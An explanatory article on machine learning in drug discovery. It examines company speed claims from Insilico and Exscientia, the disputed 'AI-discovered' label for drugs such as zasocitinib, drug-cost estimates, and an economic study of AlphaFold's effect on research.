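# AI in drug discovery: measured gains in speed, trial results and the collapse of BenevolentAI

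## How is a drug found and tested, and what can AI do in the process?

Drug discovery is the search for a molecule that can change the course of a disease. Drug development is the longer business of testing that molecule, first in animals and then in people, until a regulator allows a company to sell it. Computers have had a part in the search for decades. Cuffari (2026), in *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, traces machine learning in the field back to the 1980s and 1990s. (Machine learning is software that extracts patterns from examples, say measurements on thousands of known compounds, and uses them to predict the result for a new one.)

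Since the mid-2010s, many companies have claimed that machine learning can produce new medicines in much less time, at lower cost and with better odds of working. The industry calls these companies AI-native biotechs because machine learning was their main discovery method from the start. BenevolentAI, a London firm that left the stock market in 2025, was one of the most prominent. How much such a company can save depends on which stage of the process it speeds up, since the stages differ a lot in length and in why projects fail.

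### From a target to an approved drug

Most projects start from a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the future drug should act on. Researchers suspect that blocking or boosting the target would slow the disease, and they test this in living animals and in tissue outside the body. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, calls this work laborious and complex. Projects stop at this stage mainly because interfering with the target turns out to do nothing for the disease. A wrong target can also pass these tests, because an animal with an artificial version of a disease can be a poor guide to a human patient. This is worse, since researchers may not discover the mistake until a trial years later.

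Chemists then look for ligands, molecules that bind to the target. The standard method is high-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against the target. Projects end at this point if nothing binds tightly, or if whatever binds the target also binds closely related molecules in the body.

Most ligands, even good ones, never become medicines. Chemists make variants of the promising ones, changing a few atoms each time, until they have a molecule that binds tightly to the target but not to other proteins, dissolves, and lasts long enough in the blood. Improving one property often worsens another. According to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Driven Small Molecule Repurposing via Off-Target Prediction and Transcriptomics*, an industry consortium found that a sizeable share of these compounds fail late in discovery because they interact with unintended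 proteins or have inadequate physical and chemical properties.

The preclinical candidate, which some companies call the "developmental candidate", is the molecule that a project selects for the safety studies required before human trials. Those studies look for harm in animals, and candidates that go no further are usually dropped because they are toxic.

ITIF estimates that discovery and preclinical testing together take about five to six years. The usual source for a finer breakdown is *Cost of Developing a New Drug*, by the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2014), which measures from when chemists first synthesise the compound. On average, the first human trial starts 31 months later. That leaves very roughly two and a half to three and a half years for choosing the target and finding the right molecule, though the two figures come from different data. The table below sets the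 paper's averages beside the trial sizes that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* takes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator.

| Step | Average length (DiMasi and colleagues) | People in the trial (AIAIAI.FYI) | Usual reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis to Phase I | 31.2 months | none yet | toxicity in animals |
| Phase I: safety and dose | 19.8 months | 20 to 100 | side effects, or poor behaviour of the molecule in the body |
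| Phase II: first signs of efficacy | 30.3 months | up to several hundred | patients do not get better |
| Phase III: efficacy in large groups | 30.7 months | 300 to 3,000 | the benefit does not hold up |
| Regulatory review | 16.0 months | none | weak evidence of benefit or safety |

Each clinical figure runs from the start of one phase to the start of the next, so it includes the waiting between trials. The trials themselves can be shorter. The FDA gives ranges of several months for Phase I, several months to two years for Phase II, and one to four years for Phase III. The column adds up to 128 months, or ten years and eight months. Adding the earlier search brings the total to 13 or 14 years, within the 10 to 15 years that Cuffari and most other writers quote. Some estimates are longer. A report that ITIF cites gives 10.5 years from Phase I to approval alone, compared with about eight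 in the table.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I chiefly tests the molecule itself, including its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target treats the disease. Cuffari reports that about 90% of candidates fail in human trials and names lack of efficacy as the leading cause. Many failures in year eight or nine therefore probably result from the choice of target in year one.

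### What the $2.6 billion includes

Articles on AI and medicines often cite a cost of $2.6 billion per approved drug. The figure comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, by the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), which estimates the cost at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars. The estimate is based on spending data from ten companies for 106 drugs first tested in people between 1995 and 2007.

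Companies actually spend only $1,395 million of that. This includes spending on failures, since only roughly one drug in eight that entered trials won approval. The remaining $1,163 million is the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years they wait. The economists set it at 10.5% a year above inflation, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as 1.105 to the tenth power, or about $2.71.

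The cost of waiting adds most to the earliest spending. Including it raises the cost of research before human trials from $430 million in cash to $1,098 million, and the cost of clinical research from $965 million to $1,460 million. The early-stage figure is also the least certain, because companies cannot assign most early research to one particular drug. DiMasi and colleagues therefore compared the firms' total early-stage spending with their clinical spending about five years later, and used the ratio to estimate the early-stage cost per drug.

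Other estimates are much higher or much lower. ITIF cites one of up to $4.04 billion, which includes research after approval, such as trials in new groups of patients. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects the Tufts figure altogether. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports the charity's claim that some non-profit developers have brought out a new drug for about $50 million, or at most $186 million including failures. The $2.6 billion figure is a reasonable average for one set of companies, but almost half of it is the return investors forgo while a drug is being developed.

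### What machine learning does at each stage

The earliest use of AI is ranking targets. ITIF gives a hypothetical example from lung cancer. A team has data on 10,000 people, half of them with the disease, and on how active each of 20,000 genes is in each person. Scientists first cut the list to about 500 genes that could plausibly have a role. A model then learns to tell patients from healthy people and weights each gene by how much it helps the prediction. Genes with large weights go to the laboratory as possible targets. But a gene may be active because of the tumour and have no part in causing it. ITIF says that AI is good at finding correlations but struggles with the mechanisms behind them.

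Commercial systems draw on more kinds of evidence. PandaOmics, the target-finding software of the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, combines text analysis of scientific papers with network analysis and biological datasets, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?*

Once a project has chosen a target protein, chemists want to know its shape, because a drug has to fit into a pocket on its surface. Working out a structure by experiment could take months. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts it in minutes from the protein's sequence of amino acids. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* puts the number of predicted structures at over 200 million. Structure prediction is probably the least disputed success of AI in drug discovery, but it doesn't show whether blocking the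 protein would help patients.

The two approaches to finding the molecule are virtual screening and generative design. In virtual screening, a program places each compound from a huge library into the pocket and scores the fit, and chemists order or make only the best scorers. Generative design invents compounds. Cuffari describes models that learn the structural patterns of known molecules and produce new ones that follow them, with a second algorithm that rewards designs that have the properties the chemists asked for. With either approach, someone has to make and test the compounds. Genentech, part of the Swiss company Roche, feeds the test results back into its models and repeats the cycle, which it calls "lab-in-the-loop".

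A molecule that binds well may still poison the liver or fail to pass from the gut into the blood, so other models predict absorption and toxicity before anyone makes the compound. Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, describes a project at Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that Kazimi runs. The project had trouble with hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The team built a model of how readily its compounds pick up or lose a proton, which affects hERG binding, and was using it within nine days. This is the company's own account, but it shows the size of task these models are typically used for.

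In clinical trials, AI's typical task is selecting patients. Software finds patients whose data match a trial's entry criteria, which can shorten recruitment. The other tasks all come before the first human dose.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Because AI can be used at so many points in the process, companies can call a drug "AI-discovered" on very different grounds. Oxford professor Charlotte Deane has pointed out that the term has no definition yet, and that people did a great deal of the work in every example so far. Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases* reprints her remark from the BBC.

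AI can propose a drug's target or design its molecule. Exscientia, a British company, used its software to design DSP-1181 against a serotonin receptor that pharmacologists already knew well. Insilico credits AI with both the target and the chemical structure of rentosertib, its drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. AI can also propose a new disease for an existing drug to treat, which the industry calls repurposing. In 2020, BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19.

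The count depends heavily on which of these qualify. The most widely cited tally, by Jayatunga and colleagues, includes all of them. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-native biotechs and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, including vaccines, repurposed drugs and ordinary molecules aimed at AI-chosen targets. IntuitionLabs counts drugs in clinical development at one point in time, and lists 67 of 6,147, about 1%, as AI-discovered. AI found the target for only 24 of those 67, or 0.4% of all the drugs in development.

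The choice of companies also affects the count. A tally of drugs from AI-native biotechs leaves out any that a large pharmaceutical company designed with the same kind of software. It can also include drugs developed with little machine learning if the company behind them is known for using AI.

AI has not discovered any drug more or less alone. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, lists AI-assisted molecules in trials and concludes that all of them reached the clinic through extensive medicinal chemistry and laboratory testing. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the two patents on rentosertib name only human inventors, but this is weaker evidence because a US court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human.

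### The hard case: zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by the Japanese company Takeda, doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions. Nimbus discovered it with Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software. According to Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article by Schrödinger's editorial team, Nimbus chose the enzyme TYK2 as the target because genetic data already tied it to immune diseases and the protein suited Schrödinger's methods. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* reports that the partners already had a candidate against the enzyme's active site when research from a competitor, Bristol Myers Squibb, showed that a different site allowed much better selectivity, and they switched to that site.

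The partners used computing to find and develop the molecule. They ran a virtual screen of 2.4 million purchasable compounds, got three families of hits and developed one of them with a method called free energy perturbation. The program simulates the atoms of the protein, the drug and the surrounding water, changes one candidate into a slightly different one in small steps, and calculates from the forces between atoms which of the two binds more tightly. This calculation is based on physics, whereas a machine-learning model would predict the answer from patterns in past measurements. According to Extrapolations, the project assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory.

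Takeda's programme lead, Graham Heap, nevertheless told Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* that Schrödinger "uses AI assisted design". Earlier accounts put less emphasis on AI. In August 2022 Nimbus Therapeutics credited the drug to structure-based design and computational chemistry. Two months later it mentioned machine-learning models, but only in a general description of the company. In its two accounts of the project, Schrödinger writes about physics throughout and never mentions machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI, relying on a September 2026 article in the trade outlet PharmaVoice, says that Nimbus combined the simulations with machine learning. In the PharmaVoice article, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejected the label "first AI-approved drug", saying that Nimbus had identified the compound in 2020 and that this was "not the term I would use".

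Tummino's reluctance should carry considerable weight, since Nimbus has a strong commercial reason to accept the "AI-discovered" label. Boston Consulting Group included the company in a 2022 list of 20 AI-driven drug firms, according to Mewburn Ellis' *The brilliant dawn of AI drug discovery*. Machine learning did not choose the target or propose a new use, and its contribution to the molecule seems to have been a supporting one that nobody has measured. "Computer-designed" therefore describes zasocitinib better than "AI-discovered". The wording will soon matter, because an approval would bring headlines about the first AI drug on the market. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

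## How fast do AI companies say they find drug candidates, and how good are the figures?

AI-native biotechs mostly advertise speed, nearly always in the stages before human trials. Many of their figures describe a single successful project, but in February 2025 Insilico Medicine released figures for the 22 preclinical candidates it had chosen since 2021. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reports that the projects took about 13 months on average to reach a candidate, and that chemists made about 70 molecules per project.

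### Insilico's 22 candidates

Insilico's fastest project, run with the Chinese company Fosun Pharma, took nine months. It targeted QPCTL, an enzyme that helps some tumours escape the immune system. A drug for inflammatory bowel disease took 12 months and 115 molecules. Petrov (2025) reports in *Insilico Medicine Reports Benchmarks for its AI-Designed Therapeutics* that the slowest project took 18 months and 79 molecules, and points out that all the numbers are self-reported. Insilico usually cites 12 to 18 months and 60 to 200 molecules per project, which leaves out the nine-month project, and compares this with 2.5 to 4 years for a conventional project.

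Insilico has also published what a molecule must go through before it counts as a candidate. Petrov lists the requirements:

- tests of how tightly the molecule binds to its target, and of whether it does anything useful in cells
- laboratory measurements of absorption and of how fast liver enzymes break the molecule down
- studies of how it moves through the bodies of mice, rats and dogs
- evidence that it works in an animal version of the disease
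- 28-day toxicity studies in two species

The toxicity studies are "non-GLP", meaning the laboratory doesn't have to follow good laboratory practice, the formal quality rules for the safety studies that come next. Even so, this is a substantial amount of work. A company that wanted to look fast could declare a candidate first and do the month-long animal studies afterwards.

Insilico has since added 11 candidates. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported a total of 28 in March, naming four of the six new ones but giving no timings for them. By August the total was 33, according to Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which puts the average time from target discovery to candidate at "12-18 months". A range that wide isn't much use for spotting a trend, because the newer projects could have slowed from 13 months to 17 and still fall within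 it.

### DSP-1181, from claim to abandonment

The best-known early claim concerns DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Exscientia designed with Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. On 30 January 2020, the partners announced the start of a Phase I trial in Japan. Their statement, republished in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate Begins Clinical* (2020), says the "exploratory research phase" took less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. *World First as AI-designed Drug Starts Clinical Trials*, an article by the law firm CMS, adds that the team reviewed 350 compounds in that year, whereas a conventional project often reviews 2,500 over five years.

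The drug was meant to stimulate the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A, and the announcement credits Sumitomo's experience with this family of receptors alongside Exscientia's software. According to *AI Tackles OCD*, Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis who writes a blog for the journal *Science*, thought the software had probably saved a few months. The partners' baseline implies a saving of more than three and a half years. Lowe was guessing as an outsider, but the gap shows how much the estimated saving depends on how quickly one thinks an experienced team would have worked without the software.

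A dispute followed over how new Exscientia's drugs were. *AI drug discovery*, by CAS, which catalogues the world's published chemistry, assessed the first three in human trials by their shapes, roughly the arrangement of rings in a molecule and the links between them. Exscientia had not disclosed the exact structure of DSP-1181, so CAS worked from a patent. All three molecules that the patent specifically claims have the same shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1967. Of the 350 molecules, the patent gives test results for 38, of which 22 have the haloperidol shape and another eight have a shape that 28 other approved drugs share. CAS concluded that medicinal chemists would "more than likely" have found the molecules by traditional methods.

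Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, had said in Drug Target Review's *Discovering and designing drugs with artificial intelligence* that DSP-1181 activates the receptor fully, while existing drugs activate it only partly, and that it lasts much longer in the body. This is compatible with the CAS analysis, because chemists can attach new groups of atoms to an old skeleton and get a drug that behaves differently. The analysis may also understate the variety among all 350 compounds, because companies tend to fill a patent with close relatives of the molecule they want to protect, and only 38 examples were published. Still, the finding matters for the speed claim, because a search that ends near a drug from 1967 was probably shorter to begin with.

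Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after Phase I, although its safety profile was favourable. By 13 May 2022 the drug was no longer on the project list in Sumitomo Pharma's *Supplementary Financial Data (IFRS) for the Year Ended March 31, 2022* (2022). The 12-month claim covered only the time before the trial, so the decision to drop the drug doesn't refute it. But the project ended before any trial tested whether the molecule helps people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

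The CAS analysis includes two other Exscientia drugs. One is EXS-21546, a cancer drug that the company said it discovered in eight months, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Exscientia later stopped the trial and ended its own work on the drug, though it hoped to find a partner, according to GEN's *Pipeline Pruning*. The other, DSP-0038, is a second product of the Sumitomo partnership. Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026) still lists it for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, five years after its first trial began.

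### An outside reconstruction from 2022

The companies themselves supplied all the timings so far. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery* (Jayatunga, Xie, Ruder and colleagues, 2022) instead used the dates of patents, publications and press announcements to estimate how long selected projects had taken. The paper, by consultants at Boston Consulting Group, predates Jayatunga's tally of 75 compounds. Several projects had completed "the entire discovery and preclinical journey" in less than four years. The paper gives a historical figure of five to six years, so the saving would be at least one to two years.

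This is a smaller gain than the companies advertise, partly because it covers a longer stretch of work. The four years include the preclinical safety studies, and nobody claims that AI shortens a 28-day animal study. If a company saves two years on the search and nothing on the safety studies, the percentage saved is smaller for the whole period than for the search alone.

The evidence is also thin. Jayatunga and colleagues call discovery timelines "notoriously difficult" to measure from public data and describe their results as initial data points. They chose which projects to include, and companies are more likely to publicise projects that went well. Patent dates are imprecise, since a company may file months or years after work began. The consultancy also paid for the research, and it advises the drug companies that would buy AI services. These weaknesses don't make the estimate wrong.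 It supports a real gain in some past projects but doesn't show how common such gains were.

The same paper reports that 20 AI-native biotechs had about 160 disclosed projects in discovery or preclinical testing, against about 330 at the 20 largest drug companies. The consultants found this impressive, even though they thought AI companies were likely to over-report such projects and large companies to under-report them. But the number of projects doesn't measure speed, because a company with more money from investors can run more projects whether or not its software speeds up the work.

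### When the clock starts and stops

The figures "under 12 months", "13 months" and "under four years" cover different stretches of work. The DSP-1181 announcement doesn't define "exploratory research". Fierce Biotech describes Insilico's 13 months as the time needed to narrow a list of possible molecules down to one, whereas Insilico's August 2026 report counts from target discovery. The difference may be small for a familiar target, but finding and testing a new one is a large part of the work.

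Insilico has given the same figure, 18 months, for two different stretches of its work on rentosertib, a lung drug now in late-stage trials. Its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told TD Securities that the company had started "from scratch" with a new target and a new molecule and reached a preclinical candidate within 18 months. Fierce Biotech likewise reported that human trials had not yet begun when Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, after 18 months and about $2 million. But in its 2025 application to list in Hong Kong, Insilico wrote that it took 18 months to go from discovering the target to the first human trials. *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that the company ran further animal studies between reaching the candidate and starting those trials. Insilico's two statements can both be true only if the second 18 months began later than the first, after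 the company had found the target.

A third figure for rentosertib is more useful because it ends at the start of Phase I, a public event that a company can't easily redefine. According to an industry article that gotcha! reposted, Insilico took less than 30 months to get from the start of target discovery to Phase I, which began in February 2022. The drugs in DiMasi and colleagues' sample took 31 months on average just to get from first synthesis to Phase I, so Insilico covered a longer stretch in slightly less time. ITIF gives five to six years for discovery and preclinical testing, so Insilico took about half as long or less. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a large gain in speed, but it comes from one project, which Insilico had set out to time as a demonstration and had every reason to hurry.

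Another published figure is hard to believe as it stands. Petrov reports that the cancer drug ISM5939 went from design to clearance for human trials in three months, but Insilico's fastest project took nine months just to reach the candidate stage. Either the three months were counted from a nearly finished molecule or the figure is wrong.

Insilico itself decides when a molecule has become a candidate, which ends the search. A lenient decision would make the search look shorter and push problems into the next stage. Insilico says that 100% of its candidates have gone on to the safety studies that regulators require, except those it "voluntarily discontinued for strategic reasons", in Fierce Biotech's paraphrase. That exception makes the statistic almost worthless, since nearly every decision to stop a drug at this stage is voluntary. Regulatory clearance is a better check. By the end of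 2024, regulators had cleared ten of the 22 candidates for human trials, so at least those ten were not premature.

### Projects that never reach a candidate

An average time to candidate includes only projects that produced one. Suppose a company starts ten projects. Six reach a candidate after 13 months each, and the company gives up on the other four after a year. It can truthfully advertise an average of 13 months, but it has spent 6 × 13 + 4 × 12 = 126 months of project time on six candidates, or 21 months for each. Insilico's benchmarks cover 22 successes and don't include the number of attempts. The conventional figure needs the same correction, which might be larger. The published numbers don't show whether correcting both figures would favour AI or conventional drug discovery.

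Slow projects can also be missing because they haven't finished. Insilico's benchmarks stop at the end of 2024, so a project that began in January 2023 could be among the 22 only if it took less than two years. One that needed three years would be left out of the average. This alone will make a young company that starts more projects every year look faster than it is. The bias should fade as the slow projects finish, and Insilico's claim to an average of 12 to 18 months across 33 candidates is mild evidence that no large group of very slow projects was still unfinished at the end of 2024. Times for each of the 11 newer candidates would show whether there was such a group.

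### Easy targets and hired chemists

A project may also go quickly because the biology is familiar. If other companies have already drugged a protein, a new team can skip much of the work of proving that the target matters, and can learn from known ligands and often a known structure. Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-native biotechs favoured such targets, and suggested that the companies wanted to limit their risk and prove that their technology worked. More than 60% of the targets the companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases, a class that drug companies have worked on for decades, though only about a quarter of projects had disclosed enough detail to classify.

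DSP-1181 and EXS-21546 both fit this description. CAS found that the molecules in the EXS-21546 patent share their shapes with compounds that Janssen had patented against the same receptor in the late 2000s. Insilico's bowel drug inhibits PHD enzymes. Earlier PHD inhibitors had run into heart and tumour risks, so the team knew in advance which problems to design around. The main exception is rentosertib, whose target, a protein called TNIK, was new for this disease. It took 18 months, as long as the slowest of the 22. The new target may have slowed the work, or the company may still have been learning, since rentosertib came first.

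Hired laboratories could also explain the speed. A biotech can pay contract research organisations to make compounds and run animal tests, often several at once, which would shorten a project even if chemists chose every molecule by hand. Petrov notes that Insilico's approach includes running key steps in parallel, which requires money and good management but not machine learning.

The counts of molecules offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. If fast chemistry were the main cause, AI companies should be making more molecules per month than everyone else. They seem to make fewer:

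| Project | Molecules made | Time | Molecules per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, as CMS describes it | 2,500 | 5 years | about 42 |
| DSP-1181 | 350 | under 12 months | about 29 or more |
| EXS-21546 | 163 | 8 months | about 20 |
| Insilico's average | 70 | 13 months | about 5 |

The projects are shorter because the teams reach a good molecule after far fewer attempts. This is the strongest argument that the software matters, since one would expect fewer attempts if it ranked molecules accurately before anyone made them. It isn't conclusive, because a team working on molecules similar to known drugs would also need fewer attempts, and contract laboratories can still shorten the wait between small batches. The figure of 2,500 is also a rule of thumb, and conventional teams have long used computers to weed out compounds.

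### The baseline

The advertised time saving depends as much on how long conventional drug discovery is said to take as on the company's own time, and Insilico Medicine has switched between two figures for the conventional time. The 2.5-year figure also appears on a page about the DDD Benchmark, a test for AI models, where the company put its total at 31 candidates.

| Insilico's statement | Its own time | Conventional time |
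|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, February 2025 | about 13 months on average | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Listing application, 2025 | 18 months, for rentosertib | 4.5 years |
| DDD Benchmark page, 2026 | roughly 12 to 18 months | 2.5 to more than 4 years |
| Half-year report, August 2026 | 12 to 18 months on average | 4.5 years |

At 13 months, the company is 2.3 times as fast as a baseline of 2.5 years, 3.7 times as fast as one of four years and 4.2 times as fast as one of 4.5 years. Changing only the baseline, from 4.5 years to 2.5, therefore cuts the advantage by nearly half. The listing application attributes the 4.5-year figure to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Exscientia and Sumitomo were already using the same figure in January 2020, so it can't reflect any improvement in ordinary drug discovery since then.

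A historical average is the wrong comparison because it mixes easy targets with hard ones, and well-funded projects with ones that sat untouched while a large company reorganised. A well-funded team in 2026, with a familiar target, good contract chemists and standard modelling software, might take far less than 4.5 years without any of Insilico's tools. Judging AI requires knowing how long such a team would take, which a company's list of its own successes doesn't show.

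### What a fair test would look like

A drug company could measure AI's contribution with an experiment on its own projects. Before any laboratory work, it would register every project it planned to start and pair those whose targets were equally well studied. A coin toss would decide which project in each pair used the machine-learning tools and which used the company's earlier chemistry software. Both would have the same budget, the same number of chemists and the same contract laboratories. Timing would start on the day the company approved the project. Outside experts would define a candidate in advance and judge each molecule without knowing how the team had found it. The results would include abandoned and unfinished projects. The company would then follow the candidates at least as far as clearance for human trials, to catch any that the teams had rushed.

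The experiment wouldn't have to be large if the advertised gains are real. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation for the number of projects in each is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the natural spread in project times and δ is the difference to detect, both on a logarithmic scale. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect. Assume for illustration that σ is 0.4, so that times commonly vary by around 40%. To detect a halving of the time, δ is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and n comes to about five. In practice one would want perhaps ten in each group, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers and some projects will never finish. To detect a saving of one fifth, n rises to about 50.

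An effect as large as the one Insilico describes should therefore be detectable with about 20 projects, fewer than the company has already completed. Detecting a modest gain like the one Lowe had in mind would take many more, probably more than any single biotech could run. Finding teams willing to work without the new tools for a year or two might be harder. A large company could avoid that problem by introducing the tools to one team at a time, in random order, and comparing the teams that already had them with those still waiting.

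## What do independent studies find about AI's effect on drug research?

Outside researchers do not decide which teams get new software, so they cannot run the randomised experiments that a company could run on its own projects. They can instead look for an event that gave new information to one part of a field and left the rest much as it was. One such event came in July 2021, when Google DeepMind put AlphaFold2's first 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used the release to measure changes in laboratory work on protein structures, in basic biology and in early drug testing. Hill and Stein, economists at Northwestern University and the University of California, Berkeley, published the study through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation.

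### A natural experiment with half a million proteins

Before AlphaFold's release, solving a single protein structure in the laboratory could cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database in which specialists describe biologically important proteins by hand. Laboratories had already solved the structures of 8% of them, so AlphaFold's predictions added little information about those proteins but a great deal about the other 92%. The average confidence of the predictions was almost the same for both groups. Few biologists had expected the breakthrough, so few could have changed their plans in advance.

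Economists call this a natural experiment, but the proteins weren't divided into solved and unsolved at random. Biologists had solved the structures of the proteins they cared about most. In the four years before the release, the solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as the unsolved ones, depending on how one counts, and about 60 times as much recorded drug testing. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore be useless, so Hill and Stein compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

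Suppose biologists publish 1,000 papers a year about solved proteins and 100 about unsolved ones. The year after the predictions come out, they publish 900 and 108. Papers about solved proteins have fallen by 10%, and the same trend would have reduced papers about unsolved proteins from 100 to 90. The actual count of 108 is 20% higher than 90, so the estimated effect of the predictions is a 20% rise. Looking only at unsolved proteins would give an estimate of 8%, which is too low because something else, perhaps a funding cut, was reducing both counts.

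The method assumes that research on both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AlphaFold. Nobody can check that directly, but research on the two groups had changed at about the same rate from 2017 to 2020, which makes the assumption more believable.

### Laboratories kept solving structures

Laboratories still spend months working out protein structures, even though software can predict one in minutes. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits after AlphaFold's release was about the same as before, or slightly higher. A backlog of old projects can't explain this, since researchers collected the data for over 60% of the latest deposits after AlphaFold came out. This part of the study counts structures over time with no comparison group, so it can't show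 how many structures laboratories would have solved without AlphaFold.

Structural biologists use AlphaFold's predictions. In their most common experimental method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the resulting pattern. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure. Among proteins unlike any whose structure laboratories had already determined, the share of projects using this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the projects using the shortcut on such proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those on proteins with a close relative of known structure.

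There are also good reasons to keep doing the experiments, some of which matter for drug design. AlphaFold2 typically predicts a protein's default shape, but chemists often want to see its shape with a drug-like molecule attached. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

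### More basic research on the newly covered proteins

SwissProt's curators link each protein to the papers that add substantial knowledge about it. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures and counted the rest in three ways, because many papers cover several proteins. The table gives their estimates for the years after the release, with 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors. It also includes their estimate for drug testing.

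| What they counted | Change for unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, counted once for each protein covered | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| Papers, divided among the proteins covered | +22% | +19% to +26% |
| Papers about a single protein | +25% | +21% to +30% |
| Drug tests in the ChEMBL database | +2% | −22% to +34% |

The effect on papers grew over time and reached 35 to 40% in 2024, which is why the study's abstract gives a range of 15 to 40%. One of the papers in the data came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues, who wanted to know how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. They got the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, from AlphaFold. They guessed that it formed a complex with two other sperm proteins and confirmed this with experiments.

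The estimates for papers are precise, but they show a shift in which proteins biologists studied and don't establish that they did more research overall. If a laboratory drops a well-known protein to work on an obscure one, the gap between solved and unsolved proteins can change even though the amount of research stays the same. The number of recorded papers fell in both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones, probably because curators take years to add new papers. If they add papers about obscure proteins sooner than papers about well-known ones, that could explain some of the apparent AlphaFold effect.

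Citations partly support the view that AlphaFold caused the rise. By 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved proteins did. But only about 2% of all the protein papers cited them. A 35% rise means that about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins wouldn't otherwise have existed, or would have been about something else. If AlphaFold caused the whole rise, most of the biologists it influenced didn't cite it. This is possible, since people often look things up in a database without citing it, but other causes may also have contributed.

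Hill and Stein also compared proteins that all lacked an experimental structure. The AlphaFold database leaves out proteins of fewer than 15 amino acids, so they compared very short proteins that had no prediction with slightly longer ones that did. Research on the longer ones rose much more, but the sample was so small that the interval for 2024 runs from a doubling to a 200-fold increase. The comparison supports the direction of the main result but is too imprecise to estimate its size.

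### The missing rise in drug testing

To measure drug testing, Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database in which each record describes how one compound acted on one target in an experiment. Chemists do this testing early in a drug project, when they are looking for compounds that bind to a target and improving them, so new structures could affect it long before any drug reached a trial.

Drug testing on previously unsolved proteins rose by an estimated 2%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 22% to a rise of 34%. It may therefore have grown as much as basic research, which rose by an estimated 22% in the same period, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), NBER's own summary, reports that the researchers "do not find any shift" in early-stage pharmaceutical research, but this doesn't establish that AlphaFold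 had no effect there. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if testing had risen by about 47% or more.

The totals are noisy because companies and universities choose their targets so unevenly. Only about 1% of the proteins in the sample have any ChEMBL record from 2017 to 2024, while a few have thousands. The serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants act on, has 16,113 records from 963 experiments. A new project on one popular target can therefore change the totals more than modest work on hundreds of obscure ones.

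Any effect on total drug testing would also have been small at first, because unsolved proteins accounted for about a sixth of the dated ChEMBL records in the sample between 2017 and 2020. A 25% increase in testing on those proteins would have raised the total by about 4%.

ChEMBL also lacks experiments that drug companies keep to themselves, because its curators take most of the data from published papers. Those experiments could include the work Hill and Stein were looking for, since a company with a promising new target has a strong reason to keep it secret. About 40% of the records had no date, so the yearly counts excluded them. The comparison covers only three full years after the release, and an experiment may take a year or two to be published.

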